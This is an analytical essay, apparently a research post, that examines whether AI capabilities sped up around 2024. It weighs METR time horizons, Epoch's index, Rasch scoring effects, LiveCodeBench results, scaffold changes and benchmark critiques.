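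Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) runs a broader test, fitting eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability. It fits each curve to the early data, scores how well the curve predicts the next six months, then adds one more AI model to the early data and repeats the process. On three of the four measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

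The fourth measure came from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning tasks, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated are not independent, because the index and the mathematics set both use FrontierMath. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can train models on the tasks.

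There is little sign of another change of pace since then. Epoch's trend line, fitted to records up to June 2026, reaches 167.2 on 22 October, with a 90% interval of 163.7 to 173.1. Lee had GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 166. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that by 23 October Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead with it, and that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were just behind on 166. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named those two models as the new leaders. The trend line reaches 168.8 in early December, with an interval of 165.2 to 175.0, so a new record outside that range would be a reason to check again for a change of pace.

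The choice of benchmarks can still create or remove an apparent speed-up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's internal version of the index shows about six months of progress in two months. The choice of models also affects the result. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which was higher than Anthropic's own estimate mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

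### The scoring curve

Percentage scores can appear to speed up while ability rises steadily. Suppose a model's ability rises by one logit a year, and we follow an easy task of difficulty −1 and a hard one of difficulty 2:

| Year | Ability | Easy task | Hard task |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −2 | 27% | 2% |
| 1 | −1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 2 | 95% | 50% |

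The yearly gain on the hard task grows from 3 points to 23, while the gain on the easy task falls from 23 to 7. Someone looking only at percentages might conclude that AI had started to improve at hard tasks in particular.

Meng and colleagues tested whether this explains a pattern in METR's data. They grouped the tasks by human working time and measured how fast success rose with release date, before and after September 2024. They then fitted a Rasch model and calculated the slopes it would produce. These are percentage points a year:

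| Human time | Before | After | After, predicted by the Rasch model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The fastest gains moved from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, which is also where the Rasch model predicts them. So most of the apparent shift towards hard tasks needs no special explanation. But the model predicts nearly twice the observed gain on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and too small a gain on tasks over 4 hours.

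This check concerns which tasks improved and doesn't measure how fast ability rose, so the single ability in the Rasch model could still have sped up in 2024. Time horizons and Epoch's index already account for the S-shaped scoring curve, so their accelerations can't be dismissed as simply an effect of using percentage scores.

### What a benchmark without a scaffold can add

The unexplained gain on the longest tasks could come from better models or better scaffolds, and METR's data can't separate the two. When Meng and colleagues limited the data to one scaffold used in both periods, the over-4-hour group included only one model from after September 2024, which was not a reasoning model. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem, and its extra gain on hard tasks is not statistically significant.

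They therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that models answer directly, with no tools or action loop. People had labelled the problems easy, medium or hard before any model tried them. The data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, 350 of them hard. The analysis has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, and keep that estimate fixed.
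2. Use it to predict the results on the hard problems.
3. Measure how far models released after September 2024 exceed the prediction.

In symbols, the chance that model *m* solves hard problem *i* is

$$\text{logit}(p_{mi}) = \alpha\,\hat\theta_m + c_i + \delta \cdot \text{late}_m$$

Here *θ̂* is the fixed ability, *c* adjusts for the problem, and *late* is 1 for models released after the cut-off and 0 for the others. The number of interest is δ, the extra gain, while α sets how strongly ability affects success on hard problems. The data can't determine α and δ together reliably, so Meng and colleagues tried several values of α. With α at 1, meaning that ability matters as much on hard problems as on the others, δ is 0.40 logits (95% interval 0.16 to 0.67), which would raise a solve rate of 18% to about 25%. Their best estimate of α, 0.83, gives a gain of 0.74 logits, and the gain disappears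 only if α exceeds about 1.22.

So newer models did improve more on hard problems than their results on easier ones would predict, and no scaffold can account for it. The extra gain seems to have grown gradually. It is larger when the cut-off moves from early 2024 to the start of 2025, and in a version with no cut-off it increases throughout the period.

The result is narrower than the claim that progress sped up. It comes from contest problems that need short reasoning, which may be weak evidence about agents that work for hours. It also depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Without them, the uncorrected estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15, and an interval that allows for differences between developers runs from −0.25 to 0.73. Reasoning training, larger models and more computation per answer all arrived around the same time, so the test can't identify which of them helped. The test is also hard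 to repeat on a new benchmark because the leading models from before September 2024 are no longer available.

### The difficulty scale

A time horizon converts ability into human working time. If the conversion is uneven, the horizon's growth can speed up or slow down while ability rises at a constant rate.

Nguyen and Fithian found such unevenness in METR's tasks, where difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve *f*, shared by all 26 AIs in their analysis:

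$$\text{logit}(p) = \alpha_j - \beta\,f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *α* is the ability of AI *j* and *t* is the human time. When fitted to some families of tasks and used to predict the results on others, the curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because it improved the predictions for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

On this curve, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

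Suppose, as a simplified example, that difficulty rises by 1 unit per doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by 0.25. If ability grows by 2 units a year, the horizon doubles every six months until it reaches 2 minutes, every six weeks until it reaches 30 minutes, and every six months after that. It goes from 2 to 30 minutes in half a year, instead of the nearly two years it would take if difficulty rose at the usual rate. An analyst would find an acceleration and then a slowdown, even though ability grew at a constant rate.

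METR's published chart seems to avoid most of this distortion. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates without converting them to human time, the points almost matched METR's horizons after rescaling, with an R² of 0.996. METR's method tracks ability quite closely because it forces a straight line through the flat stretch. A bend in its chart is therefore unlikely to come from that stretch alone. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again for tasks longer than the current 30 hours.

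Measurement problems are greater at the top of the range. Before METR corrected it, a penalty on steep curves raised some recent horizons by up to about a third of a doubling, and early ones by less.

METR's March 2026 note describes two further problems that affect the newest models most. One comes from failures on very easy tasks. If the fitted curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success on some tasks but the model solves only 90% of them, the curve becomes shallower, which can raise the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

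Errors in the human completion times tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. To correct for this, METR added extra random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no error. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

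An error of that size in the last point equals about 0.65 doublings. It would steepen a trend fitted to nine models at three-month intervals by 0.17 doublings a year, and one fitted to only the last five by 0.52. Claims of a recent acceleration are usually based on the shorter period.

The correction also makes one surprise look smaller. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes finding month-old forecasts much too conservative in early 2026. At the 2019–2025 pace of slightly under two doublings a year, the previous record of about five hours, for Opus 4.5, would have grown to about 6.5 hours by the release of Opus 4.6. The published estimate for Opus 4.6 was far higher, at 12 hours, but the corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes is only about an hour above the trend.

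### The tasks and the critics' case

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the 14 tasks of one to four hours behind the 2025 records are easy to target. Their topics are public, so a developer could train towards them, perhaps without meaning to. Even without such training, 14 tasks are few enough that a 50% success rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, or 0.9 doublings of task length if success falls by 0.6 logits per doubling. The real error is smaller because tasks of other lengths also inform the estimate. Repeated runs don't reduce it much, because many tasks give the same result every time. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

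METR has looked for signs that models were trained on its tasks, particularly Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell a lot when the public tasks were excluded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research engineering tasks behind most of the fall. METR thinks the model is just good at this type of work. If so, a few tasks still had a large effect on the latest record. None of these checks would detect training on private problems that resemble METR's.

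A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* replies that the trend goes back six years and that other data sets show similar growth. Both points are good evidence for exponential growth in general, but they don't support a recent speed-up, which is a departure from that trend.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up was based on six models, and treats Time Horizon 1.1 as the confirmation. But Time Horizon 1.1 is not an independent test, because it shares 155 tasks and 1,707 runs with the original version, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Its steeper trend is also due in good part to the change of tasks. A useful check is to leave out one family of related tasks at a time and see whether the change of pace still appears.

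Ceilings can distort the most recent part of the trend in either direction. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Because the best models fail few of the tasks, the data hardly constrain the upper end of the curve. The safest check is to end the series before the ceiling and see whether the acceleration still appears.

Critics also question the human completion times. A review that shares its title with the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, points out that the times come only from people who persisted and succeeded. METR agrees that its times are imperfect, and thinks they probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people it hired had little background on each task. Making every time too long by the same factor wouldn't change the measured pace, so the error matters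 for an apparent acceleration only if it changes with task length.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) makes the more basic objection that several growth curves fit the data about equally well. METR replies that an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that comparison used models released up to March 2025. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A commenter on the post replies that METR's fit already includes most of that variation. Even by Moss's account, the error is in the level of the horizons and would move forecasts by no more than about a year.

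### The scaffold

A new scaffold can look like a change of pace in the models, as a small simulation shows. Nine models appear at half-year intervals, and better weights double the horizon exactly twice a year. The last three models run in a new scaffold that doubles any model's horizon. The last column gives the best fit of two lines that meet at an estimated breakpoint, the method Ho and colleagues use.

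| Release (years) | Scaffold | Horizon (doublings since the start) | Fitted line |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.0 | Old | 0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | Old | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | Old | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | Old | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | Old | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | Old | 5 | 5.3 |
| 3.0 | New | 7 | 6.6 |
| 3.5 | New | 8 | 7.9 |
| 4.0 | New | 9 | 9.2 |

The fit shows the pace rising by 30%, from 2.0 to 2.6 doublings a year, although the models' rate of improvement never increased. It also puts the break at year 2, a year before the first model ran in the new scaffold, so an analyst looking for a cause around year 2 would miss the scaffold change. The error would not be visible on the chart, because every point is within 0.4 doublings of the fitted line, which is well within the uncertainty of a typical METR horizon.

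A larger scaffold improvement produces a larger false acceleration. If the new scaffold quadruples the horizon, the pace seems to rise by 60%. The scaffold would have to increase the horizon tenfold for the pace to appear to double, so one ordinary upgrade is unlikely to explain a doubling by itself. A series of upgrades could explain it, as could one upgrade combined with errors in the latest horizon estimates.

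Three checks can expose the problem:

1. **Fit each scaffold separately.** Both parts of the simulated series then have a slope of 2 doublings a year, and the acceleration disappears.
2. **Leave out the newest scaffold.** The bend disappears here too, but this check also removes the newest models, so it would hide a real acceleration that began with them.
3. **Run an older model in the new scaffold.** The model from year 2.5 would score 6 instead of 5. Subtracting that one doubling from the last three results restores the straight line. If the model still scored 5, the scaffold would be a much less likely explanation.

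The third check is the most informative, but it should include more than one older model because a scaffold may help new models more than old ones.

Most of the runs needed to apply these checks to the 2024 acceleration do not exist. METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, but it tested only models from 2025. Measures that depend little on scaffolds are the best substitute, but their results conflict. Epoch's mathematics index, which uses problems with definite answers instead of agent tasks, shows an acceleration, while WeirdML, which allows five attempts and no outside tools, does not.

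Some of the missing runs can still be done. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024 with downloadable weights, has an index score of 129.0, almost the same as the GPT-4o version from the following month. Running the Llama model in both a current scaffold and one from 2024 would give a direct estimate of how much the newer scaffold adds to a model from before the break.
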